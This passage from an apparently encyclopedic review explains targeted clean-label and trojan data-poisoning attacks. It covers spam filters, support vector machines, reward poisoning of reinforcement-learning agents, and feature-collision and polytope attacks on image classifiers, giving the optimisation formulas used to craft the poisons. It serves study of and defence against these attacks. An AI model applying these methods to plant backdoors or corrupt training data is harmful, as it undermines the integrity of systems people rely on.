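# Targeted clean-label and trojan poisoning attacks, from image classifiers to reinforcement learning

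## What training-time attacks are and how their success is measured

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data to control how the trained model behaves. It is one of the main subjects of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Researchers first tried it on security software such as spam filters, then on image classifiers, and later on agents that learn by trial and error to play games or move robots. They worry about poisoning because developers rarely make or check all the data they train on. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites Open Images, a collection of roughly 9 million pictures scraped from the web, and notes that it is often infeasible to vet data properly at that scale.

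Most of the systems in this literature are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters, which in a neural network can be millions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm goes through examples that each carry a label ("dog", "frog") and nudges the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Developers then freeze the parameters and use the model on new inputs. The literature calls this stage test time, even when the model is in ordinary use.

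### Attacks on training and attacks on inputs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they occur at the training stage or the deployment stage. In an evasion attack, which occurs at deployment, the attacker alters the input until the model gets it wrong, without changing the model. For instance, the attacker might put black and white stickers on a road sign, and would generally have to alter a second sign to have it misread too. A poisoning attack occurs during training and changes the model itself, so the fault is already present when the input arrives.

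Indiscriminate poisoning raises a model's overall error, while targeted poisoning changes its output only on chosen inputs and leaves general performance intact. NIST notes that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in the accuracy figures developers already monitor. A targeted attack that causes one extra wrong answer in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which no developer would notice.

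Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write the targeted attacker's task as one optimisation nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{X_p \in \mathcal{C}} L\big(F(x_t;\theta'),\,y_{adv}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(F(X_p \cup X_c;\theta),\,Y\big)$$

Here $X_c$ is the clean data, $X_p$ the poisons, and $Y$ the labels for the whole training set. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisons the attacker may use, for example images that differ only slightly from clean ones. $F$ is the network, $x_t$ the attacker's target input, and $y_{adv}$ the class the attacker wants for it. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which produces parameters $\theta'$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses poisons so that the network with those parameters classifies $x_t$ as $y_{adv}$. The attacker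 would have to train the whole network to score a single candidate set of poisons exactly, and most attack methods are ways to avoid doing so.

### With and without a trigger

Suppose a contractor wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, described how this could work. The contractor sends the client spam that contains the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. The client's filter trains on these messages and gives those names a higher spam score. When the real bid arrives, the filter diverts it, although nobody has touched the bid. In the vocabulary of later work the bid is the *target instance*, the specific, unaltered test input that the attacker wants misclassified. Spam is the *base class*, the class into which the attacker wants it to fall. (Some papers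 call this the "targeted class", which is easy to confuse with the class the target really belongs to.)

A *backdoor*, which some papers call a *trojan*, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a *trigger*, a particular pattern or event. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol, because someone has tampered with its training images, but still identifies everyone else. The attacker must act both during training, by altering the data, and at test time, when someone has to wear the shirt. The advantage is that the attack works even on people the attacker didn't know about during training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses "targeted" only for poisoning without a trigger and lists backdoors separately, but both kinds of attack leave the model's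 behaviour on most inputs unchanged.

Attacks are much easier when the attacker controls the labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs or both. An attacker who can set labels needs only a few mislabelled training examples to succeed against a single target, so research on attacks without a trigger mostly assumes the attacker can't set them. In a *clean-label attack*, every altered training example still carries the label an honest expert would give it. The contractor's messages meet this definition because they really are spam, as does a photograph whose pixels the attacker has changed too slightly for a labeller to notice. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform and antivirus tools supply the labels.

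Backdoor research began with attackers who could change both training images and their labels. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and relabels them. Later clean-label variants leave the labels correct and typically need more poisoned images to work.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network and data completely. An attacker without that knowledge can train a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the victim's network, and hope that poisons made for the surrogate also work on the victim. The victim may train from scratch or fine-tune, which means adjusting a network that somebody else has already trained on new data. Fine-tuning often changes only the network's last layer. The *feature space*, made up of the values from the layer before it,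 where similar inputs lie close together, then stays fixed, and an attacker who knows it can work out where a poison will fall within it. The feature-collision attack of 2018 relies on this. Cinà and colleagues add a setting where the victim outsources training to the attacker, who only has to return a model that passes an accuracy check.

### Poisoning before deep learning

The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Nelson and colleagues followed with SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Their indiscriminate version sent messages containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. For the version aimed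 at one message they took 20 legitimate e-mails as targets and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of a target's words, 60 per cent of the targets still changed classification. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16 per cent of the training mail; with an inbox of 5,000 it should be 6.)

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. The classifier's solution shifts smoothly when one training point moves, so they could calculate which direction to move a mislabelled point to raise the error, then move it that way step by step. In hand-picked runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, one such point raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. In a further experiment in *Security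 Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), an attacker needed at least 4 to 6 per cent of the training data to cause the same error.

Neural networks have no such tidy solution. One answer was to run some steps of training and differentiate back through them, and in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) fewer than 6 per cent of poison points almost doubled the error of a simple digit classifier. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided retraining altogether. They estimated how much extra weight on a training example $z$ would change the loss on a test example $z_{test}$:

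$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{test}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{test},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The two gradients give the directions in parameter space that change the loss on each example fastest. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how much the rest of the data limit movement in those directions. A related formula gives the small change to the training image that would raise the test loss most. Koh and Liang used it to make changes to training images that a person could not see but that flipped a network's predictions on test images. The derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that training has fully minimised it. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, but the estimates still proved useful for them.

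### Reinforcement learning in brief

A classifier answers one question at a time. In reinforcement learning an agent makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what it meets next. At time step $t$ the agent observes a *state* $s_t$, such as the screen of a game or a robot's sensor readings, and chooses an *action* $a_t$. It receives a number, the *reward* $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state according to the *transition* probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, here a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In the basic setting nobody supplies the correct action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return:

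$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the *advantage* of the action. Many training algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and other actions less likely.

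Suppose a simulated car is in a state where braking is worth 8 and accelerating is worth 3, and its policy brakes 80 per cent of the time. The state's value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. Braking has an advantage of +1 and accelerating has an advantage of −4, so training makes braking more likely. An attacker then adds 6 to the reward whenever the car accelerates with a trigger in view. If nothing later in the drive changes, accelerating is now worth 9 when the trigger is present, the state's value becomes 8.2, and the advantages become −0.2 for braking and +0.8 for accelerating. The unmodified training algorithm now makes the car more likely to accelerate at the trigger. Accelerating is the *target action*, which the attacker wants the agent to take when the trigger is present. TrojDRL, an early attack on game-playing agents, tampers with rewards in this general way.

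Altering rewards during training is called *reward poisoning*. It is static if the attacker fixes the altered values in advance, and dynamic if they depend on the state and its estimated value. For example, a preset bonus of 6 for the action the attacker wants would fail in a state where braking was worth 20, but a dynamic attack can raise the bonus there. Goldblum and colleagues survey studies, from before anyone planted triggers in policies, in which attackers altered the rewards of bandits until the bandits preferred an inferior option. Bandits are simple learners whose choices bring rewards but do not lead to new states.

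In *offline* training, the agent learns from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, which an attacker can poison in advance, much like an image dataset. In *online* training, the agent produces its own training data. Its current policy determines which actions it tries and therefore which states it reaches, and the results change the policy that collects the next batch. The attacker can only tamper with steps that occur. For example, an attacker who wants to reward acceleration near the trigger can't do so if the agent stops accelerating there early in training. Each successful alteration also changes the data the agent collects later. Methods built for classifiers didn't have to deal with this, because an image dataset doesn't change in response to the network trained on it.

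### What a success rate counts

The *attack success rate* is how often the attacker's chosen output occurs, but the experiments used to measure it differ a great deal.

| Attack | What the researchers run | What they count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison aimed at one image | 100 trainings | 60 trainings in which the target falls into the base class | 60% |
| Backdoor in a classifier | 1 training, then 9,000 test images with the trigger | 5,400 images that fall into the base class | 60% |
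| Backdoor in a policy | 1 training, then 500 time steps with the trigger in view | 300 steps in which the agent takes the target action | 60% |

When a poison targets one image, a 60 per cent success rate means the attack has a 60 per cent chance of working against a newly trained victim model. Each training run gives one success or failure, so even 100 runs leave a standard error of about five percentage points. The success rate also depends on the choice of target. Schwarzschild and colleagues drew a new combination of network, target image and base class for each of their 100 trials, after finding that some earlier papers had tested only one target image or one network initialisation.

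The classifier's 60 per cent figure was measured on thousands of images but only one trained network. Another training run might give 95 per cent or 10 per cent.

A poisoned policy's success rate should be compared with how often an untampered agent takes the target action in the same states. If the poisoned policy takes that action in 60 per cent of 500 triggered states, and an untampered agent takes it in 200 of them, the trigger accounts for only 20 of the 60 percentage points. Actions at different time steps are also correlated, so two agents with the same success rate over triggered states can cause very different numbers of crashes. Suppose a car crashes only after ten accelerations in a row. If each step were an independent draw with a 60 per cent chance of acceleration, ten in a row would happen about 0.6 per cent of the time. An agent that obeys the trigger completely on six drives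 out of ten, and ignores it on the other four, would crash on 60 per cent of them.

A backdoor also has to stay hidden, so researchers report how well the model works without the trigger. For classifiers they use accuracy on clean images, and for policies they use *benign return*, the total reward a poisoned agent earns when no trigger is present. The scale of return depends on the task, so the percentage drop from a clean agent's return can understate the damage. If random play earns 360, a clean agent 400 and a poisoned agent 380, the poisoned agent's return is only 5 per cent below the clean agent's, but its gain over random play is half as large.

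The *poisoning rate*, the share of training examples or time steps that the attacker alters, is also an unreliable basis for comparing attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the poisoned percentage stays the same. A rate of 1 per cent means 50 poisoned images in a dataset of 5,000, but 500 in a dataset of 50,000. In reinforcement learning, even a rate of 0.1 per cent amounts to 10,000 altered time steps over ten million.

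### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory experiments on image classifiers can establish that an attack works under stated conditions and, by changing one condition at a time, which of them it needs. The same researchers usually play attacker and victim, so a high success rate does not show how often real victims meet those conditions. Simulations can test attacks on reinforcement learning policies in a similar way. They are easy to repeat, but they leave out many effects of cameras, motors and weather, and the experimenter can give the attacker access to the training process that an outsider might never get. Trials on physical robots test whether a trigger still works under those effects, but usually over few runs.

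A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. Its practical value depends on how closely real training matches those assumptions, for example that the agent finds the best possible policy. Comparative tests run several attacks or defences under the same conditions, so their results can be compared, at least under those conditions. Observation of real data sources can show whether an outsider could insert poisoned data, and occasionally that someone did. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has, because a successful targeted attack barely changes ordinary accuracy, so the victim may have no reason to look.

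## The poison frog experiments

An attacker who can't set labels needs a training picture that any labeller would call, say, a frog, but that the network processes almost as if it were the airplane in the target photograph. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) described a way to compute such pictures and tested them on two image classifiers. A single poison worked every time when the victim trained only the network's last layer. When the victim trained all the layers, one poison failed, and the attack needed about 50 poisons and an additional technique to work a little more than half the time.

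The attacker in these experiments knows the victim's network, including all its parameters, but not the data the victim will train it on. This is plausible because many developers fine-tune a published network, such as ResNet or Inception, that was first trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and an attacker can download the same network. The attacker does not control the training procedure and only has to get some images into the training set, for example by posting them on a website for a scraper to collect.

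### Feature collision

The attacker chooses a target image $t$ and a *base image* $b$, an ordinary picture from the base class, and then looks for the poison $p$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the position of image $x$ in feature space, so the first term is the squared distance between poison and target in that space. The second term is the squared distance between poison and base in pixels, weighted by $\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the poison looking just like the base but may leave its features far from the target's, while a small $\beta$ brings the features close but may make the changes to the image visible. A good poison keeps both distances small, so a labeller labels it "frog" while the network's last layer receives features that are nearly those of one particular airplane. Shafahi and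 colleagues call this a collision in feature space.

To find the poison, the attacker starts from the base image, $x_0 = b$, and alternates two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1}) - f(t)\|^2, \qquad x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

The forward step changes the pixels in the direction that brings the image's features toward the target's fastest, regardless of how the image looks. Its size depends on $\lambda$. The backward step averages the result with the base image, which moves every pixel slightly back toward its original value.

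The method works because some small changes to an image change its features a lot. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the network computes one feature from them, $f(x) = x_1 + 20x_2$. The base is $(0, 0)$, with a feature value of 0, and the target is $(10, 0)$, with a feature value of 10. Because the second pixel counts twenty times as much as the first, the attacker can match the target's feature value by raising that pixel by half a unit. Copying the target would also match it, but would move the poison 10 units from the base and make it look exactly like the target. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best poison is about $(0.025, 0.499)$, which has a feature value of 9.998 and is only 0.50 from the base.

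The two steps find it quickly. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the forward step goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.02, 0.4)$, where the feature value is already 8.02, and the backward step shrinks both pixels by about 0.01 per cent. After the next round the feature value is 9.61. (If the attacker keeps going, the steps as published settle at 9.999 rather than 9.998, because the backward step gives the pixel term half the weight it has in the objective.)

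Real networks have similar steep directions. Koh and Liang, in their attack on training images, compared each change with the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The change was less than 1 per cent of that distance in pixels, but about as large as that distance in the network's features.

The victim then trains on the poison with its correct label. The last layer of a classifier divides feature space with flat boundaries, and to fit the poison it has to put it on the base class's side. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, state that for the attack to succeed, the trained network must classify the poison correctly and the target must lie closer to the poison than the boundary does. Being the target's nearest neighbour in the training set isn't enough, since the boundary can still run between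 the two. That would be difficult in the two-pixel example, where the gap is only 0.002 wide. The target also isn't in the training set, so training doesn't use its true label to keep it on the correct side.

### One poison against frozen features

Shafahi and colleagues first attacked InceptionV3, an image network trained on ImageNet. They kept every layer fixed except the last, which they trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. After they removed images that also appeared in the training data, their test set held 698 dogs and 401 fish. They targeted each of these 1,099 images separately. For each target, they made one poison, added it to the 1,800 clean photographs, and trained the last layer from random weights for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The base images also came from the test set, so the attacker needed none of the victim's photographs. The search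 for each poison ran for at most 1,000 rounds, stopping earlier if the poison came as close to its target in feature space as the two closest training images were to each other, a distance of 3 units.

All 1,099 targets fell into the base class, and in the median case the network gave the wrong answer with 99.6 per cent confidence. Accuracy on the test images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.4 at worst, from 99.5 per cent. (At that accuracy the clean network would already have misclassified five or six of the targets, which hardly changes the result.)

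Koh and Liang had tried the same task with influence functions. By altering one training image, they flipped 335 of 591 targets, or 57 per cent. With two altered images they flipped 77 per cent, and with ten, all but one. Shafahi and colleagues present their 100 per cent as an improvement on the 57 per cent, but the two attacks worked under different limits. Koh and Liang altered an image already in the training set, by so little that its pixel values stayed the same after rounding to 8 bits. Shafahi and colleagues added a new image, and in their main experiment they only penalised the total change to it.

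In a published review, one of the paper's NeurIPS (2018) reviewers called the comparison "somewhat misleading" for this reason. The supplement reports a version in which no pixel may change by more than 2 levels out of 255, and the success rate is again 100 per cent. It attributes this limit to Koh and Liang, but the limit they describe is tighter. So feature collision was probably the stronger attack, but the gap between 57 and 100 per cent doesn't measure how much stronger.

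The perfect score is also due in large part to having fewer training examples than features. In the two-pixel example, the boundary is a single threshold on a single feature. Moving it beyond 9.998 to accommodate the poison would misclassify every genuine member of the target's class with a lower value, so training would probably leave the poison on the wrong side and the attack would fail. InceptionV3 has 2,048 features, and the boundary can tilt in any of those dimensions. Fitting the last layer means choosing 2,048 weights so that each training example's weighted sum of features has the right value for its label. The 1,801 examples, including the poison, give 1,801 equations in 2,048 unknowns. Such a system has infinitely many solutions as long as no example's features are a weighted sum of the others'. (The paper's condition, that there are no duplicate images, isn't quite enough.) The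 last layer could therefore fit the poison almost wherever the attacker put it, without misclassifying any clean training example.

In the supplement, Shafahi and colleagues add 900 cats, which makes 2,700 clean examples and three classes, each with its own 2,048 weights. The attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they drew, and accuracy on clean test images was 96.4 per cent. They warn, however, that an attacker can't generally expect 100 per cent success even when the features are frozen. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) support this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They poisoned 1 per cent of a ten-class training set. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4 per cent of the targets that clean networks had been least confident about classifying correctly during training, and on 1.2 per cent of those they had been most confident about.

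To see how the poison worked, Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the decision boundaries of clean and poisoned networks. The angle averaged 23 degrees, and most of the change happened in the first epoch, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on long training. They don't report the angle between two clean networks trained from different random weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the 23 degrees the poison caused. A turn that large from one example is at least mathematically possible. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poison can turn a linear classifier enough to plant a backdoor, although their attack needs a trigger at test time.

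### When every layer can change

For the harder case, Shafahi and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Their network was a cut-down version of AlexNet, small enough to retrain hundreds of times. After 200 epochs on clean data, it classified every training image correctly but only 74.5 per cent of test images. The victim starts from these weights, which the attacker also knows, and trains all the layers for 10 more epochs on the clean images plus the poisons. This resembles updating a working model after collecting new data.

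Shafahi and colleagues began with a single poisoned frog image, optimized over 12,000 rounds to match one airplane image in feature space. Before retraining, the two images overlapped there. After retraining, the frog was back with the other frogs, the airplane was still with the other airplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved. They conclude that retraining had corrected the network's early layers. The poison exploits a flaw in how those layers extract features, and training on it with the correct label removes the flaw.

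The same thing happens in the two-pixel example if training can change $f$. The flaw is the factor of 20 on the second pixel. If training reduces it to zero, the poison's feature value drops from 9.998 to 0.025, close to the base's, while the target's stays at 10. The network then fits the poison and classifies the target correctly.

The attacker therefore has to give the poison something in common with the target that training can't easily remove. Shafahi and colleagues lay a faint copy of the target over the base image before they compute the poison:

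$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1 - \gamma)\, b$$

They call this a watermark, and $\gamma$ is its opacity. At 30 per cent, a pixel that is 100 in the frog and 200 in the airplane becomes 130. In the two-pixel example, the base moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 0)$, and the poison computed from it is about $(3.02, 0.35)$. Training can still remove the factor of 20, but the poison's feature value then falls only to 3.02. To bring it closer to the base class, training has to reduce the weight on the first pixel, which the target also depends on. Halving that weight lowers the poison to 1.51 and the target from 10 to 5.

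A real network has many more features and can learn some detail that separates the target from any one poisoned frog image. The attacker therefore makes each poison from a different base image. To classify the target correctly, the network must then find features that separate it from all of the poisons at once while keeping it among the other airplanes. Fifty unrelated frog images have little in common except that each shows a frog and contains a faint airplane. In Shafahi and colleagues' plots of a successful attack, retraining moves the poisons back towards the frogs, and the target moves with them.

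Whether a picture with a 30 per cent overlay still counts as clean-label depends on what a labeller would notice. Shafahi and colleagues think an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly call the poisons frogs, and point out that the labeller doesn't know which airplane to look for. But they say that a 50 per cent overlay is noticeable, and that their airplane-and-frog poisons look less clean than their bird-and-dog ones. They report no test with labellers. Even without an overlay, the target can show through. Zhu and colleagues explain that a collision forces hundreds or thousands of feature values to match the target's, and that drawing parts of the target into the picture is often the easiest way to match so many. One of their examples, a photograph of a hook made to collide in several networks at once, contains almost a whole fish.

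### How often fifty poisons worked

Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 and ran 30 trials at each setting, with random targets and random bases. They counted a trial as a success only if the network assigned the target to the base class, not another wrong class. Adding poisons always raised the success rate, and using a fainter overlay lowered it. With 50 poisons, about 0.1 per cent of the training set, roughly 60 per cent of attacks caused the network to classify a bird as a dog. With 30 trials, that figure has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues also don't state that all the random targets were correctly classified before the attack, and a network with 74.5 per cent accuracy will misclassify a few birds as dogs even without poisoning.

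An attacker who can choose among targets should do better with unusual ones. An image far from the rest of its class has few training examples around it, so poisoning can change the network's answer there without causing many other errors. Shafahi and colleagues picked the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the lowest confidence, and attacked each with 50 poison frogs. They succeeded on 70 per cent, against 53 per cent for random airplanes. If the figure for random airplanes comes from 30 trials, the gap of 17 points is only about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. Unusual targets are probably still easier to attack, since Xu and colleagues found a much wider gap between easy and hard targets.

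In the supplement they take the attack apart, using one airplane that the clean network recognised with about 70 per cent confidence:

| Version of the attack, 50 poisons | Result |
|---|---|
| Different bases, overlay and collision | Target becomes a frog |
| One base for all the poisons | Fails |
| No collision, only the overlay | Fails |
| No overlay, only the collision | Fails |

Making every poison from a single base image resembles adversarial training, a common defence against doctored inputs in which developers train a network on many doctored copies of an image under the correct label. Fifty poisons made from one frog likewise make the network better at recognising that frog however the attacker disguises it, so the attack fails.

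Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the attack needs all three ingredients, but one target isn't enough to establish that. The complete attack fails on nearly half of random airplanes, so each weakened version might have failed on this target and succeeded on another. To show how much each ingredient contributes, they needed to measure success rates over many targets.

An overlay isn't always necessary. StingRay, an attack from *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), doesn't use one, though it also moves correctly labelled base images towards the target in a network's deeper layers, and the victim updates all the layers. But its poisons take up at least 4, and sometimes all, of the 32 places in a training batch, the small group of examples from which the network computes each update. Shafahi and colleagues object that an attacker may have no way to arrange this. Their own 50 poisons are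 added to a set of 50,000 images and appear in batches by chance. The overlay may therefore be one way to make up for a small number of poisons, though the comparison is imperfect because StingRay also measures changes to the image differently.

### Turning the boundary or moving the target

According to Shafahi and colleagues, the attack works differently depending on whether the features are frozen. If they are, the target stays in place in feature space and the decision boundary rotates until the target is on the wrong side. If every layer can change, the network moves the target across a boundary that stays where it was. A developer who compared the last layer's weights with those of a clean model might therefore notice an attack on frozen features, but would see almost no difference after an attack on the full network.

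The plots from the CIFAR-10 runs support this account directly, because they show where the poison, the target and the boundary were before and after retraining. The broader claim that full training makes a network harder to poison has weaker support, because the two experiments differ in much more than the number of layers trained:

| | Last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV3 | Small AlexNet |
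| Task | Dogs or fish | Ten classes |
| Clean training images | 1,800 | 50,000 |
| Starting weights | Random in the last layer | Already trained on the same clean images |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0000185 |
| Poisons per target | 1 | 50 with an overlay |
| Turn of the boundary | 23 degrees on average | A fraction of a degree |

The reviewer who questioned the comparison with Koh and Liang also asked for both kinds of training on a single dataset such as CIFAR-10, and still found the claims "too speculative" after reading the reply. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a particular problem because a last layer that starts from trained weights and moves in tiny steps for 10 epochs may not turn far, whatever the data. With 50,000 training images, one poison might also have failed on frozen features, because the last layer would no longer have had more weights than examples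 to fit.

### What the attacker had to know

In both experiments the attacker computed the poisons on the same weights that the victim's training started from. This matters because a collision depends on the network's weights. In the two-pixel example the poison depends entirely on the factor of 20. If the network computed $20x_1 + x_2$ instead, the same poison would have a feature value of about 1 and the target would have a value of 200. Shafahi and colleagues didn't test their poisons on a network the attacker hadn't seen, although one of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for this. Zhu and colleagues later found that collisions tend to fail on such networks.

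The attacker also has indirect information about the training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker never looks at the 50,000 training images but has a network that has already fitted all of them. The victim then retrains on those same images, so the features should change little except in response to the poisons.

The attacker lacks this stability when the victim trains a network from random weights. The network has no finished features to collide with when the attacker computes the poisons, and those that form later will depend on the random initial weights and the order of the data. Shafahi and colleagues call their second setting end-to-end training, but it is fine-tuning of all the layers, so their results can't show what would happen if the victim trained from scratch. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), two of whom also worked on the poison frog paper, write in *MetaPoison*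 that feature collision fails when the victim does so, because it needs a known feature extractor that changes little after the poison is added.

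## Experiments on clean-label poisoning of unknown or newly trained networks

Unlike feature collision, four attacks from 2019 and 2020 do not require a known, nearly fixed network. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope target victims who fine-tune a network the attacker has never seen. MetaPoison and Witches' Brew also work on networks that the victim trains from random weights.

### Surrounding the target

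Because a collision in one network rarely carries over to another, an attacker can train several surrogates and look for poisons that collide with the target in all of them, but Zhu and colleagues found that such poisons never succeeded more than half the time on any victim network. Their own attack, Convex Polytope, only requires that some weighted average of several poisons match the target:

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\{c^{(i)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

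Here $f_i(t)$ is the target's position in the feature space of surrogate $i$, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the poisons. The weights $c_j^{(i)}$ are nonnegative, add up to 1, and may differ between surrogates. In each feature space, the possible weighted averages form a convex polytope with the poisons as its corners; with three poisons, it is a triangle. Each pixel of a poison must stay within a fixed distance of the same pixel in its base image.

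If the target lies inside the polytope, a last layer that puts every poison in the base class must put the target there too. The last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the base class's lead over any other class is also a weighted sum plus a constant. Its lead at a weighted average of several points is therefore the same weighted average of its leads at those points. Suppose the target's features are three quarters of one poison's plus one quarter of another's, and "frog" leads "airplane" by 1 at the first poison and by 5 at the second. At the target, "frog" leads by 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target is outside the polytope, some linear classifier will put every poison in the base class but not the target.

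The guarantee applies only if the target is inside the polytope in the victim's own feature space. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, and a feature space usually has hundreds, so in an unfamiliar network the target will almost never be exactly inside. The attacker hopes it will still be close enough to be misclassified.

Zhu and colleagues tested Convex Polytope by training networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuning the last layer on 500 others, including five poisoned ships. In each attack, they tried to get one of 50 frogs classified as a ship. The attacker computed the poisons on 18 surrogate networks with six architectures, using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units and so makes each surrogate behave like many slightly different ones. The eight victim networks had different weights from the surrogates, and two had architectures the attacker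 hadn't used. The attack succeeded on about half the frogs or more for most victims. When the victim fine-tuned every layer, the attack almost always failed until Zhu and colleagues built polytopes at several depths of the network at once. It then succeeded over 60 per cent of the time against architectures that were among the surrogates, but rarely against GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates'.

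### Centring the target

Convex Polytope's objective falls to zero as soon as the target is inside the polytope, even if only just. Take a single feature, with the target at 10 and two poisons at 9.9 and 14. The target is between them, so the attacker stops. If the first poison has a value of 10.2 in the victim's network, the target is outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, therefore fixed all the weights at $1/k$, so that the poisons' plain average has to match the target. In the example that average is 11.95, and the attacker has to keep going until the poisons are at, say, 8 and 12. (Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as their objective with equal weights. That description fits Bullseye Polytope, where each poison can be far from the target as long as their average isn't.)

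Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation, which let Aghakhani and colleagues cut the time per target from 1,002 minutes to 47 in Zhu and colleagues' setting. A version that averages over several dropout draws beat Convex Polytope by about 7 percentage points when the victim trained only the last layer, and by 27 when it trained every layer. To check that centring was responsible, they tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally did worse as the weights became more unequal.

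Attacks failed mostly because the victim's fine-tuning data included genuine frogs very close to the target, and the network sometimes classified even the poisons near those frogs as frogs. Using more poisons raised the success rate, from 43 per cent with five to 58 per cent with ten.

In most of these tests the attacker didn't know the victim's network but had the data it was first trained on. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 per cent of the time, roughly half the usual rate. The number of surrogates also matters. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope with a single surrogate succeeded on 85 per cent of targets when the victim used that same network, and on 10 per cent when the victim used the same architecture with different weights.

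Aghakhani and colleagues also targeted an object rather than a single photograph of it. They computed the poisons from the average features of five views of a car, then tested the victim on views the attacker hadn't used. The victim misclassified about half of these as the attacker intended, 16 percentage points more than when the poisons were computed from one view.

### Looking a few steps ahead

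Both polytope attacks, like feature collision, rely on features that exist before the victim starts training. Against a victim who trains from scratch, the attacker has to go back to the two-level problem, in which the poisons must make the attacker's loss low after the whole training run. Huang and colleagues approximated this in MetaPoison by simulating only the next two training steps:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{train}(X_c \cup X_p;\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{train}(X_c \cup X_p;\theta_1)$$

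$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\,\nabla_{X_p} L_{adv}(\theta_2)$$

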